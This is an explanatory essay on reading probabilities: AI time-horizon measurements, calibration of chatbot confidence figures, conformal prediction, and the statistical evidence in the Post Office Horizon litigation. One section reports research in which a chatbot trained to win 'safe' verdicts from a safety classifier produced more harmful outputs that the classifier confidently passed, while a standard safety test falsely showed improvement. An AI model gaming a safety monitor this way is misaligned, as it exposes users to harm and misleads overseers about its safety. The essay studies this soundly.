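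Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complained that people alarmed by the chart had overlooked how low a bar 50 per cent is, and wanted to see figures for 95 or 99 per cent. The 99 per cent figure is hard to estimate. Extending the Opus 4.6 curve to 99 per cent would give a horizon of about 20 seconds, but that figure is unreliable because the data barely constrain that end of the curve. METR estimates that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. Roughly the same number of tests without a failure would support a claim of 99 per cent reliability. Far fewer than 1 in 100 of the tasks could be faulty, because if 2 per cent were impossible to pass, even a perfect model would score 98 per cent and appear to have no 99 per cent horizon.

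The 50 per cent horizon is very uncertain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks from the existing ones and refitting the curve. For Opus 4.6 the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has few very long tasks and that the model could do nearly everything in it. An upper limit is hard to find when a model seldom fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's David Rein insisted people should take the words "extremely noisy" literally. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

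METR's March note showed that the horizons also depend heavily on the analysis. METR had found a mistake in its fitting method, a penalty that made all the curves slightly too flat. Correcting it lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. Trying other reasonable curves lowered recent 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and as much as doubled 80 per cent horizons. Altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes improved its record but lowered its 50 per cent horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to stay shallow to account for failures on easy tasks.

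Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop seems to come from a few public tasks on which the model did especially well. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on any of them. The human times are rough too. About 80 per cent of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and expert estimates are worse. Correcting for these errors might take another 25 to 40 per cent off the 12 hours, though the researcher was very unsure of that correction. Most of these changes stay inside the published error bars, but that is partly because the bars are wide.

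Later analyses suggest that the trend is much more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

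Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remained exponential on tasks that a computer can mark. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of those evaluations useful. Someone choosing work for an agent would learn more from a few trials of that work than from the agent's time horizon.

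### When 50 per cent is good enough

Whether to act on a 50 per cent chance depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose a tool marks some of a firm's incoming invoices as duplicates, and half of those it marks really are. The firm pays a £20 late fee if a clerk withholds payment on a genuine invoice, and loses £180 if she pays a duplicate. For 100 marked invoices, withholding every payment costs 50 × £20, or £1,000, while making every payment costs 50 × £180, or £9,000. She should therefore withhold payment on marked invoices, even though the tool is wrong about half of them.

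To find the threshold, let p be the chance that a marked invoice is a duplicate. Withholding payment costs £20 × (1 − p) on average, and paying costs £180 × p. The two are equal when p is 20/(20 + 180), or 10 per cent. In general, it is worth acting on a claim when its probability exceeds

cost of acting on a false claim / (cost of acting on a false claim + cost of ignoring a true one).

If the tool instead marked invoices as genuine, and only half of those it marked were genuine, the clerk should not pay them on that basis. Acting on a wrong result would now do nine times as much harm as ignoring a right one, so the threshold is 90 per cent. The threshold is 50 per cent only when the two mistakes are equally harmful, which is roughly the assumption behind the civil standard of proof. A threshold of 98 per cent, like the one METR mentions for some tasks, implies that acting on a wrong result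 does 49 times as much harm as going without a right one.

The clerk may also be able to check an invoice by phoning the supplier. If each call costs £5 and always settles the matter, checking all 100 marked invoices costs £500, half as much as withholding payment on all of them. At these prices, checking is the cheapest option when p is between about 3 and 75 per cent. But if she discovers that the tool is always right about one supplier and always wrong about another, she can stop calling those two and lose nothing. If the 50 per cent was only the seller's guess, her first few calls are worth more than the money they save, because they also show her how far to trust the tool on later invoices.

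## What does an AI system's own confidence figure tell the person using it?

The clerk's invoice tool came with one figure for all the invoices it marked. Many AI tools attach a separate figure to each answer, so one invoice might carry "85 per cent" and the next "60 per cent". If those figures are reliable, the clerk can phone only about the doubtful invoices. Their reliability depends largely on how the tool produces them.

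One source of a confidence figure is the model's internal probabilities. A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and at every step it computes a probability for each possible next token. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) took the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D on multiple-choice questions and scaled them to add up to one. For open questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability it gave to "true".

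A designer can also run the model several times and count how often the results agree. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had models continue a piece of reasoning ten times from the same point and counted how many continuations were consistent with the original. The tax tool that was always wrong about inheritance tax could score 100 per cent on this measure by giving the same wrong answer every time.

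Gani and colleagues compared this agreement measure with two others on the same reasoning, one using token probabilities alone and one combining them with the model's internal activity. On a set of hard expert questions, the model QwQ-32B had an average confidence of 70 per cent by agreement, 61 per cent by token probabilities and 82 per cent by the combined measure. It answered 11 per cent of the questions correctly. The measures describe steps of reasoning rather than final answers, so they need not match that 11 per cent. But a user who saw only "82 per cent confident" could not know that another formula would have given 61. The 61 isn't a probability in the ordinary sense, because the researchers calculated it by dividing a raw score by 8 and capping the result at 1.

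The easiest method is to ask the model to write a number. The model generates that number the same way as the rest of its text, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that it may reflect "learned rhetoric rather than internal uncertainty". In the tests reported in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), written confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities for the same questions.

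The strongest models can do much better, but a user can't count on it. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that two of them beat a human tester at judging their own multiple-choice answers. It also reports that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, and that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on every type of question. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models a quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro both gave confidence figures that averaged about 98 per cent, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97 per cent of the time and Gemini-3.1-Pro 84 per cent.

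Finally, the figure may come from a separate classifier, a model that takes an output and returns the probability that it is harmful. OpenAI's moderation service works roughly like this, although its scores are not meant as probabilities.

### Right on average, and no help with any one answer

To check whether a tool's confidence figures are calibrated, a tester groups its answers by stated confidence and compares each group's figures with how often the answers were right. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, ran this check on unsolved mathematics. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50 per cent likely to settle, and give its chance of settling each. Removing problems that were unclear or already solved left 87. The stated chances implied that the model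 would solve about 54 of these, but it solved 9.

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

In every band, stated confidence is far higher than the actual success rate. The average gap, weighted by the number of problems in each band, is 51 percentage points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error.

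The figures were still of some use, because the model did better on problems it rated more highly. It solved 4 of the 17 that it rated at 75 per cent or more, and 5 of the other 70. If someone picks one solved and one unsolved problem at random, the solved one has the higher rating about 71 per cent of the time (counting ties as half). On this common measure of discrimination, 50 per cent is no better than chance and 100 per cent is perfect. The estimate is rough because the model solved only nine problems, but a mathematician could reasonably use the ratings to decide which problem to try first, as long as she did not treat them as probabilities.

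The opposite case is a tool with perfect calibration and no discrimination. Suppose three tools each answer 1,000 questions and get 850 right. The flat tool marks every answer "85 per cent". The sorting tool marks 800 answers "95 per cent", of which 760 are right, and 200 answers "45 per cent", of which 90 are right. The inflated tool marks its 850 right answers "99 per cent" and its 150 wrong ones "90 per cent". A user has time to check 200 answers and starts with those given the lowest figures.

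| | Flat tool | Sorting tool | Inflated tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated? | yes | yes | no |
| Errors among the 200 answers she checks | about 30 | 110 | 150 |
| Errors left in the other 800 | about 120 | 40 | 0 |

With the flat tool, she might as well check answers at random. Its 85 per cent figure is accurate, though, so she can use it to decide whether to use the tool at all. If a mistake would be serious enough that she needs 90 per cent confidence, she should rely on none of its answers. If she needs only 80 per cent, she should rely on all of them. The inflated tool is excellent for finding errors but dangerous for anyone who takes its figures literally, since a user with a threshold of 80 per cent would accept all 150 wrong answers.

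Real tools fall well short of the ideal. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews studies in which language models' confidence on factual questions usually scored between 70 and 85 per cent on the same measure of discrimination. The paper also simulates a well-calibrated model that scores 71 per cent and gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5 per cent by withholding its least confident answers, the model would also have to withhold 52 per cent of its correct ones. With a score of 85 per cent, it would still have to withhold about 28 per cent of them.

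### Four readings of "85% confident"

Even a good figure can mislead someone who misunderstands what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *When Should I Trust This?* with interviews, a survey and an experiment. They interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who regularly used AI, and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a drug's side effects. Some mock-ups showed confidence as a percentage under each reply (85% for high, 30% for low), while others used labels or wording.

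All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but, as with the chance of rain, they had to guess what the figure was a percentage of. Some took it for the chance that the answer was right. Others took it for the share of the answer that was accurate, or for how closely the answer followed its source. One believed that a very confident chatbot had already "double-checked", so she would not need to. Several switched between conflicting readings during a single interview.

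Different readings of the figure call for different actions. Suppose an answer about a drug makes 20 statements and carries the figure 85 per cent. If this is the chance that the whole answer is right, there is a 15 per cent chance of at least one mistake. If it is the share of statements that are right, three are certainly wrong and the user has to find them. If it measures how closely the answer follows a source, all 20 could be wrong if the source is wrong. A user who thinks the figure proves that somebody has checked the answer will probably not check it herself.

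Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact, but some said a percentage was vague unless the chatbot explained where it came from. Interviews with eight young people can show that some people hold these views, but not how common the views are.

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. Of these, 79 per cent thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about a medical matter, compared with 59 per cent for everyday questions such as recipes. Most (947) checked chatbots' answers some of the time, 14 always did and 39 never did. Those who checked mostly searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common methods, so people seldom request the information they say they want.

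The experiment had 5,151 participants, also American adults who used AI. Each spent at least 30 seconds looking at one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one, which in the case of the drug gave a starting dose five times too high. The researchers added one of five indicators or none at all:

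- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same message in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85 or 30
- icons of the sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the answer was correct and rated their trust again.

The indicators had little effect. People who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on average, and people who saw low confidence rated it at 3.62. That difference is about a sixth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary. Even with a low-confidence warning, the average rating was well above the middle of the scale. Participants also rated correct and wrong answers similarly, at 3.78 and 3.63. The type of indicator had even less effect. Participants trusted labels slightly more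 than percentages, by 0.13 of a standard deviation, and no type clearly differed from the others in perceived accuracy.

Once participants knew whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on their trust, but correctness made a difference of nearly two standard deviations. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust fell by 1.4 points if the answer was wrong and rose by about half a point if it was right. The fall was larger if the chatbot's stated confidence had been high.

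This fading doesn't count against confidence figures, because a forecast adds no information once the result is known, and chatbot users are rarely told the result. The small effects before participants learned the result are more discouraging. However, the participants had no decision to make, and each saw only one answer, so they could not learn whether the chatbot's figures were reliable. The researchers also paired high and low confidence with both right and wrong answers, so the figures could not have helped anyone spot a mistake. A calibrated figure that people see every day might influence them more.

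### What people infer when there is no figure

Chatbots usually show no confidence figure, so users have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well users do this. In their first experiment, 122 Americans each saw 40 questions along with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. The participants estimated the chance that each answer was correct without seeing the model's internal probability.

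Steyvers and colleagues found that the models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people's estimates did, a difference they call the discrimination gap. Given one right and one wrong answer, the model's probability was higher for the right one 75 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 59 to 60 per cent for people's estimates, which is little better than guessing. People's estimates were also further from the models' actual accuracy than the models' probabilities were, a difference called the calibration gap. On multiple-choice questions, people's estimates were mostly too high.

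In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also had the models open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They then selected the cases where this phrase happened to match the model's internal probability, to simulate a chatbot that reports its doubts accurately. Both gaps narrowed in those cases, but people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because most didn't know enough about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

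These models are now old. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so people would probably overestimate accuracy by less on everyday questions. The experiments still show that a model can hold useful information about its own reliability that its prose does not convey.

### A set of answers with a promised hit rate

Conformal prediction expresses doubt by returning a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a percentage. It is designed so that a stated share of such sets will contain the right answer. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, imagine a patient, John Smith, who has disease A, B, C or D. An ordinary program might answer "B", or "B, 75 per cent". A conformal predictor might return "B or D" at a confidence level of 95 per cent, and the doctor can then order a test that distinguishes between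 the two. A higher confidence level generally requires larger sets, and at 100 per cent the set would contain all four diseases and be useless.

The method can be added to any model. Suppose a hospital wants a hit rate of 90 per cent and has records of 99 past patients with known diagnoses.

1. For each past patient, it calculates how badly the true diagnosis fits the model's prediction, for instance as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that diagnosis.
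2. It sorts these 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
3. For a new patient, it returns every disease whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 in 100 chance of being within the cut-off. This holds no matter how bad the model is, although a bad model will produce large sets.

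The 95% guarantee applies to the method's results over many patients. Bellotti and Zhao themselves describe their example as "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability", which a doctor could easily take as a statement about John Smith. But if his symptoms are unusual, the method could be right far less often for patients like him, and the guarantee would still hold as long as it was right more often for everyone else.

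A promised hit rate can also hold on average but fail for particular groups. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give the example of a skin clinic where 95 per cent of the patients are white and 5 per cent are black. A hit rate of 92 per cent for white patients and 62 per cent for black patients averages just over 90, which would meet a promise of 90 per cent. They found a similar pattern in photographs of seven skin conditions. The overall rate was as promised, but the sets included the right answer more often than promised for ordinary moles and less often for every other condition, including melanoma. The promised rate also failed to hold on tissue images from new clinics until the researchers recalibrated the method with 1,000 images from those clinics.

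Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, examined forecasts for people at risk of Alzheimer's disease, where the method returns ranges of future test results instead of sets of diagnoses. In 57 of 68 combinations of high-risk group, model and promised rate, the ranges were right less often than promised for the high-risk group, even though the overall rate held. In one dataset, ranges with a promised rate of 90 per cent were right for only 82.5 per cent of visits by patients with severe symptoms.

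A hospital can calibrate the method separately for each group, but only if the group is large enough. With records of 9 patients, setting the cut-off at their highest score covers a tenth patient only 9 times in 10, so a promise of 95 per cent coverage requires at least 19 patients. When Zhong and colleagues calibrated separately for people with two copies of a high-risk gene variant, they aimed for 95 per cent coverage but reached only 58 per cent. Pooling more of the data raised this group's coverage to 93 per cent and restored the promised rate for nearly every high-risk group. A hospital cannot calibrate separately for each individual without further assumptions, because it has no records of past patients exactly like the next one.

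A promised hit rate can also be as uninformative as the flat tool's 85 per cent. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that when there are only two possible answers, such as benign and malignant, a method could keep a 90 per cent promise by returning both answers in 90 per cent of cases and only the wrong one in the rest, so that every definite answer was wrong. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports that such sets of answers helped people in a pre-registered experiment, but *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) cautions against generalising from any single experiment of this kind.

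### Harmful outputs that a classifier scores as safe

An average over all outputs can hide how a safety classifier treats the harmful ones, which matter most. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, tested Jev, a commercial classifier that returns the probability that a chatbot's response is harmful. They used it as a cheap first check. Responses with a probability below 7 per cent passed, those at 93 per cent or above counted as harmful, and the rest went to a stronger model. The researchers call a harmful response that passes the first check a confident miss.

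On 1,609 responses that people had already labelled, Jev's figures were very well calibrated, with an average gap of 1.4 percentage points. Yet Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses (11 per cent), though it never confidently flagged a harmless one.

These results are compatible because they refer to different groups of responses. Jev sent 19.4 per cent of the responses for a second opinion and confidently flagged at most 237, so it must have confidently passed between about 1,060 and 1,300. The 30 misses are 2 to 3 per cent of those passed, which fits stated probabilities of under 7 per cent. A reader told that "only 2 to 3 per cent of passed responses are harmful" may conclude that only 2 to 3 per cent of harmful responses pass (the transposed conditional), when the true figure is about four times as high.

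The calibration also depends on the base rate of harmful responses, which was about 1 in 6 in the test. If attackers raised it to 1 in 2 and Jev treated each kind of response as before, 11 to 13 per cent of the passed responses would be harmful, although each would still have a figure below 7 per cent.

When Lee and colleagues raised the threshold to 99 per cent confidence, the misses fell to 1.9 per cent of harmful responses, but 63 per cent of all responses then needed a second opinion. Adding another classifier of the same type helps less than one might expect, because their errors overlap. Llama-Guard-3 confidently missed 15 of the same 30 responses, whereas independent errors would have produced about 3 shared misses.

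Some of these misses may be matters of opinion. Two people labelled 200 responses from a later stage of the study, and by their final labels Jev had confidently passed 10 harmful ones. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of the 10. But the two people often disagreed, and no confident miss was labelled harmful by both.

Confident misses can become more common if developers train a chatbot to score well with the classifier. Lee and colleagues did this with a Llama model, rewarding it for each verdict of "safe". Among its responses to harmful requests, the share that the classifier confidently passed but another classifier labelled harmful rose from 2.4 to 3.9 per cent in one run and from 2.0 to 3.7 per cent in a second. The model's score on a standard test of resistance to attacks improved during the same training, so a developer who looked only at that test would have thought the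 chatbot was getting safer. When the reward was Jev's probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict, the share of confident misses fell in all 11 runs.

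## What does a tiny chance of malfunction prove in court?

Someone who confuses two percentages about a classifier will misjudge it. In court, the same kind of mistake can lead to an innocent person being held responsible for a computer's error. This mistake was central to the statistical evidence in *Bates v Post Office*, part of which the English High Court tried in 2019 as the "Horizon Issues".

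Subpostmasters run most British post offices as small businesses. From about 2000 they had to do their accounts on Horizon, a computer system Fujitsu built for the Post Office. If Horizon recorded more money than the branch held, the subpostmaster's contract required her to cover the shortfall. Courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting on evidence from Horizon between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). In the civil case, 587 claimants said that many of the shortfalls existed only in the computer. One question for the court was whether Horizon was "robust" and "extremely unlikely to be the cause of shortfalls in branches".

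### Two in a million

The Post Office's expert on this was a software specialist with a doctorate in theoretical particle physics. Worden (2018), in *Expert Report of Dr Robert Worden*, called Horizon "a very robust system" compared with others he had worked on in banking, retail and government. He accepted that it had bugs, as all large commercial systems do, but thought that its safeguards had stopped nearly all of them from causing significant errors in branch accounts. He supported this with a calculation:

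1. The Post Office had 13,560 branches on average. Over 19 years they produced about 3 million sets of monthly accounts.
2. Suppose that a bug similar to a known one struck 16 times, costing about £1,000 each time. The chance that it struck any one set of accounts is 16 in 3 million.
3. The claimants' branches handled only 0.37 times as many transactions as the average branch, so their chance is about 16 in 8 million, or 2 in a million.
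4. If Horizon had 100 such bugs, the chance that one of them struck a given branch in a given month would be 100 times as high, or 1 in 5,000.
5. For that chance to reach 1 in 10, Horizon would need 50,000 such bugs.

The experts had found only a handful of bugs, and he thought no commercial system could go live with 50,000. He concluded that the claimants "cannot credibly assert" that bugs caused their shortfalls.

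The arithmetic is sound. The report gave the chance as 2 in 10 million in one place, which the expert corrected before his cross-examination, but he had calculated the 50,000 from the right figure. The judge wondered whether the expert should have added the chances for different bugs, but did not reject the calculation for that reason. Adding is a good approximation for events this rare. With 50,000 bugs, the exact chance that at least one strikes is 9.5 per cent instead of 10.

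The conclusion doesn't follow, because two in a million is the chance that the bug strikes a set of accounts picked at random, and the claimants' accounts were not picked at random. By the same reasoning, a complaint from any of the 16 branches that the bug did strike would almost certainly be false. In *This guy should never be let near a witness-box again*, Dawson, a retired mathematician with legal training, calls the argument "complete nonsense" and compares it to a murder trial in which the defence argues that the defendant is very unlikely to be guilty because Britain has only one homicide a year per 100,000 people.

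A second calculation had the same flaw. The expert estimated the total losses from all of Horizon's bugs and assumed that they fell evenly on all branches. *Resolving disputes through computer evidence*, a Bentham's Gaze blog post from the week of the judgment, reports that the claimants' share was then at most £25,000, while they were claiming £18.7 million. In the witness box, the expert put the maximum at about 0.5 per cent of their claims, which would be about £94,000. Either figure would make the claims look absurd if the claimants were typical subpostmasters.

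### A dinner for people called Penny Black

Patrick Green, the claimants' barrister, challenged that assumption with an example, recorded in the official transcript, Opus 2 International's *Horizons Issues* (2019). He asked the expert to suppose that 1 in every 500,000 people in Britain is a woman called Penny Black. The expert agreed that the chance of meeting one at a dinner with 50 other guests would be about 1 in 10,000. Green then said that Royal Mail had celebrated the 175th anniversary of the Penny Black stamp in 2015 by inviting people of that name, and asked what the chance would be if the 50 guests came from that list. The expert said it was obviously high, because such specific knowledge "changes the whole ball game".

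Green then showed the expert the court order that set up the litigation, under which only people who claimed to have suffered a loss could join. The expert replied that he did not see how this fundamentally altered his calculation.

Worden said that his duty to the court was to be neutral, and that he could not take the claimants' case as true when he calculated how likely it was. He was making an assumption about bugs rather than about claimants, namely that a bug "does not pick on claimants more than other people". The next day, in a passage that Dawson quotes, he added that the claimants had chosen to become claimants long after their shortfalls, and that this choice could not have "somehow caused Horizon several years previously to rain bugs on them". It also counts in his favour that the court had asked about shortfalls in branches generally, and that he had at first understood that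 the experts were not being asked to address evidence about individual claimants. For a statement about Horizon as a whole, it is reasonable to estimate how many of the 3 million accounts were hit by bugs.

He was also right that joining a lawsuit doesn't cause bugs, but new information can change a probability without causing anything. Dawson points out that police suspicion doesn't cause a man to have committed a murder, but it may be evidence that he did. Taking account of how the claimants came to be in court also doesn't require believing them. Dawson imagines a man of doubtful honesty and bad eyesight who looks at tossed coins lying on the ground and picks out the ones he says are heads. Nobody should be certain that any given coin he picks shows heads, but it would be foolish to put the chance at 50 per cent. Treating the claimants as random subpostmasters therefore wasn't neutral,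 because it gave their reports of shortfalls no weight.

The expert also assumed that the claimants' branches were no more prone to bugs than others. The report said that he had "shown" this, but under questioning he agreed that this meant he had thought about it and could find no reason why they should be more prone.

Mr Justice Fraser rejected the expert's method entirely in December 2019. He held that the claimants were "not a random sample", because they had selected themselves on the belief that Horizon had cost them money. The effects of bugs were not random either. One bug, named after the village of Dalmellington, seems to have affected only outreach branches, a small minority of branches, and another affected only foreign-currency transactions. The Dalmellington bug had probably been in the system for five years before anybody discovered it, and it disrupted branch accounts in that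 time. The expert's method would have made this overwhelmingly unlikely. The expert had also counted only the bugs that somebody had found, and had relied on Horizon's good record in service, which was itself in dispute.

The judge thought one omission was serious enough on its own to undermine this evidence. The expert had argued that money lost through a bug has to turn up somewhere else, but had not noticed that the Post Office kept unexplained surpluses in a suspense account and credited them to its own profits after three years. A report that the expert had read raised this point.

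### The chance of a bug and the chance that a bug is to blame

Invented numbers make the mistake easier to see. Suppose 400 of 3 million sets of accounts have a shortfall, and someone has traced the cause of each one.

| | Sets of accounts |
|---|---|
| Shortfall caused by a bug | 100 |
| Shortfall caused by the subpostmaster's theft or mistake | 300 |
| No shortfall | 2,999,600 |

The chance that a set of accounts picked at random contains a shortfall caused by a bug is 100 in 3 million, or 1 in 30,000. The chance that a shortfall picked at random was caused by a bug is 100 in 400, or 1 in 4. The second figure is 7,500 times the first, although both are based on the same 100 shortfalls caused by bugs.

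The second figure doesn't depend on the 2,999,600 accounts without a shortfall. If there were ten times as many of them, a bug would affect only about 1 account in 300,000, but 1 shortfall in 4 would still be due to a bug. The chance that a bug caused a given shortfall depends on how often bugs cause shortfalls compared with how often other things do, whereas the Post Office's expert had compared bugs with accounts. By his method, the 1 in 30,000 chance would have to be 3,000 times higher, with bugs causing 300,000 shortfalls, before a claimant had even a 1 in 10 chance of being right. In the table, a claimant with a shortfall already has a 1 in 4 chance.

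Strictly, he left out a condition by using the chance of a bug in any account as if it were the chance of a bug in an account with a shortfall. A prosecutor using the same table can reverse a condition instead, an error called the transposed conditional. Among the accounts of blameless subpostmasters, only about 1 in 30,000 shows a shortfall, so the prosecutor concludes that a subpostmaster with a shortfall is very unlikely to be blameless. But 100 of the 400 with a shortfall are blameless, and a jury that accepted the prosecutor's reasoning would convict all 100. Lawyers call this version of the error the prosecutor's fallacy.

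Even with the mistake corrected, a claimant with no other evidence would lose, because one in four is well short of "more likely than not". But suppose bugs usually leave a duplicate entry in the computer's records, and investigators find duplicates for 90 of the 100 shortfalls caused by bugs and for 30 of the other 300. If this claimant's records contain a duplicate, her shortfall is one of 120, of which bugs caused 90, so the chance that a bug caused hers is 3 in 4 and she should win. A judge who wrongly started from 1 in 30,000 would have reached about 1 in 3,300 with the same evidence and ruled against her.

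Joining the lawsuit can be evidence in the same way. If 80 of the 100 victims of bugs sue, but only 60 of the other 300 people with shortfalls do, bugs caused 57 per cent of the claimants' shortfalls. If victims of bugs are no more likely to sue than the others, the figure stays at 25 per cent. Nobody could know the real numbers without first finding out what had caused each shortfall. That is why Bentham's Gaze describes the corrected argument as circular and argues that statistics added little in this case.

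The rise in convictions might at least have made investigators suspicious. Mayer Brown reports 90 convictions of subpostmasters in the 11 years before 1999, or about 8 a year, compared with more than 50 a year from 1999 to 2015. Perhaps Horizon caught thieves whom paper accounts had missed, or the Post Office prosecuted more readily. But a sixfold rise that coincided with a new accounting system should have made the Post Office want to examine the system.

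### Can a percentage alone win a civil case?

If the table were reversed, bugs would have caused 300 of the shortfalls and subpostmasters 100. If all the detailed records were also lost and all 400 subpostmasters sued, each could prove that bugs caused three-quarters of such shortfalls, but none could prove anything about her own. Taken literally, the civil standard of "more likely than not" would mean that all 400 should win.

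The argument for letting the claimants win is that it produces fewer wrong verdicts. The court makes 100 mistakes if it finds for all of them and 300 if it finds against them all. If the court has no way to tell the claimants apart, no other rule can be expected to produce fewer than 100.

Many judges and philosophers nevertheless resist treating a probability alone as proof. In *Smith v Rapid Transit* (1945), a driver in Massachusetts said that a bus had forced her into a parked car at night. She had not identified the bus, but only one company was licensed to run a bus service on that street. The state's highest court held that mathematical chances somewhat in her favour were not enough. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. Any one of them is slightly more likely than not to have climbed the fence. If that were enough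 proof, the organisers could sue all 1,000 for the price of a ticket and win every case, including those against the 499 who had paid.

One explanation for this resistance is that a class statistic doesn't depend on the facts of the case. The 75 per cent would be the same if this claimant had taken the money herself. A witness's account would usually change if the facts had been different, and a barrister can test it by asking where the witness was standing. Defenders of statistics reply that witnesses are fallible too. If a certain kind of witness is right three times in four, a court that relies on such witnesses will be wrong as often as one that relies on the 75 per cent. That seems correct, so anyone who prefers the witness needs a reason other than accuracy.

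A better reason may be that a verdict based on what happened in the particular branch encourages both sides to take care. If the Post Office always had to pay, a subpostmaster would gain nothing by counting her cash carefully. The Post Office, in turn, would have little reason to find its bugs if subpostmasters always had to pay, as their contracts in effect required.

A court could also award each claimant three-quarters of her loss. If each shortfall was £1,000, the Post Office would pay 400 × £750, or £300,000, which is what its bugs had cost. But every claimant would get the wrong amount: 300 would receive £250 too little, and 100 would receive £750 they were not owed. This approach is also hard to reconcile with the all-or-nothing view English judges take of past facts.

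A party that holds detailed records but offers only a percentage invites suspicion that the records would hurt its case. Mr Justice Fraser's objection was partly of this kind. He called the expert's calculation a short cut around the technical history of Horizon, which the claimants' expert had examined bug by bug, and said he would have refused to let a statistician give evidence. He thought a court deciding a dispute over one branch's accounts should look at what happened in that branch during the period in question, whether the alleged bug existed and what effects it had. It makes no difference that the bug did not affect millions of other accounts. He did not have to decide what a court should do when only the percentage survives.

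### The presumption that computers work

In the earlier criminal trials, the Post Office did not need a calculation to show that Horizon was reliable, because English law presumed it was. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept computer records out of criminal trials unless the prosecution met certain conditions. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office wanted this changed because prosecutions could fail on technicalities. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, Parliament repealed the section, and a common-law presumption that the computer was operating correctly replaced it. The presumption is rebuttable, which means it no longer applies if there is evidence of a fault. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises the presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can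 show otherwise.

The presumption is weakest in the cases where courts need it. It seems reasonable for computer records in general, since nearly all of them are accurate, and Lord Hoffmann remarked in a 1997 case that nobody needs expertise in electronics to know whether a computer is working properly. Dawson objects that a system which rarely fails will look perfect to almost everyone, expert or not, and only the few people it fails will know better. Those few are also the people most likely to dispute its records in court. Similarly, the "2 in a million" figure was of little use to the court in judging branches that had a shortfall.

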